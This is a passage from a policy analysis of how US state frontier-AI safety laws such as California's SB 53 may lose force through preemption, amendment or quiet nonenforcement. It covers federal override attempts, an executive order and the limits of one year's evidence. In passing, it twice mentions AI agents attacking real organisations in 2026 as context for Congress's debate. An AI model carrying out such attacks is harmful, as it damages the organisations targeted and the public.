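SB 53 is probably easier to defend in court than the social media law, because it requires developers to disclose facts, such as which tests they ran on a model, and lets them write their own frameworks. But a developer could argue that any estimate of how likely its model is to kill more than 50 people is a disputed prediction, which the state shouldn't force it to publish. A court that accepted this argument might strike down the risk assessment requirement and leave the rest of the law in place.

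### Attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In November congressional leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The final defence bill did not include the provision.

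The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried another route in September 2025, when it asked whether state AI laws might in effect prohibit telephone and internet services, which a 1996 law bars states from doing. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general answered in December that the agency had no authority over AI, because the 1996 law concerned telecommunications. Their objection seems strong, since requiring a developer to publish a safety plan has little to do with whether people can use a telephone.

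On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order criticised Colorado's act by name, which may have added to the pressure on the state's legislators to replace it.

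An executive order cannot by itself override a state law. That takes a court ruling, action by an agency with the right powers or an act of Congress. So although the order was a serious threat, California's attorney general could still enforce SB 53 the day the law took effect. If officials became less willing to bring cases because they feared losing federal money, the order would have weakened SB 53 in a way that was hard to see.

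Gaikwad and colleagues note that Congress had still not passed a preemption law in 2026. The proposals they examined focused on the development of AI and exempted states' purchases of AI for their own use. Frontier AI laws regulate development directly, so they are more vulnerable to preemption than many others. For example, a state could keep its rules on how a benefits office uses AI but lose its rules on how OpenAI tests a model.

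By November, attacks by AI agents had changed the debate in Congress. Reuters reported that legislators were under growing pressure to act and that some proposed requiring independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. Any bill the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can still veto what it passes. A bill that only removed state laws would probably have trouble passing. A compromise that replaced them with federal safety rules might have a better chance, since developers want one set of rules and many Democrats want stronger ones. Republicans could also try again to attach preemption to an urgent bill before the new Congress meets.

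Such a compromise would count as preemption in the table of ways a law loses force, even if the federal rules were stricter. The federal enforcer might have more money than California's, but if its leaders lost interest, enforcement could fade and no state office could take over.

### Which threats were public

The events so far fall into several of the eight categories:

| Event | Type | Result |
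|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2025 postponement | Weakening amendment | Succeeded |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Repeal, with a new law | Succeeded |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | Weakening amendment | Succeeded |
| xAI's suit over training data | Attempted court invalidation | Judge refused to block the law in March 2026 |
| Budget and defence bill provisions in 2025 | Attempted preemption | Failed |
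| FCC inquiry | Possible step towards preemption | Attorneys general dispute the agency's authority |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Pressure for preemption | Could not override state laws by itself |
| Midas Project's complaint | Alleged violation | No confirmed investigation in February 2026 |

Almost all of these threats were public. They involved votes, lawsuits or signed orders, and most drew press coverage and organised opposition. The ones that succeeded were amendments by the legislatures that had passed the laws, and they changed duties before those duties took effect.

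A smaller change in federal policy received less attention. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to notify people affected by certain uses of AI and, in some cases, let them opt out. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the Trump administration's April 2025 replacement guidance kept agencies' inventories of AI systems and people's right to appeal, but removed the notice and opt-out requirements. Both documents were public, so this was not quiet nonenforcement. Still, the change required no legislative vote, and someone who checked only whether the inventories still existed would have missed it.

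Like a count of repeals, the table leaves out anything that nobody recorded, so it may make quiet neglect look rarer than it is.

### Why 2026 cannot test the prediction

Downs's model predicts what happens after people lose interest in a problem, but in 2026 politicians and reporters were paying more attention to AI. Although few Americans named it as the country's main problem, AI agents had attacked real organisations, voters were fighting data centres, and attorneys general could win attention by suing OpenAI. Enforcement under those conditions is weak evidence of what the same officials will do when the subject no longer helps them.

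The laws are also too new to judge. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year by December, and even a law that was certain to fade within ten years would probably show no sign of it that early.

One year of a law working is weak evidence that it will last. By the earlier calculation, a law with a yearly fading rate of 0.02 has about a 98 per cent chance of getting through a year without fading, and a law with a rate of 0.2 still has about an 82 per cent chance. One good year therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to one. A single law would have to keep working for about nine years to favour the lower rate by five to one, and years of unusually high attention should count for less than ordinary years.

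The first years can show whether SB 53 is enforced at all. A public enforcement case would be the clearest sign, but published incident reports or evidence that officials had questioned a developer's framework would also help. The suit against OpenAI does not count if it rests only on older laws. If there is no such activity while interest is high, and no visible enforcement in 2036, SB 53 would belong with the laws that were never enforced.
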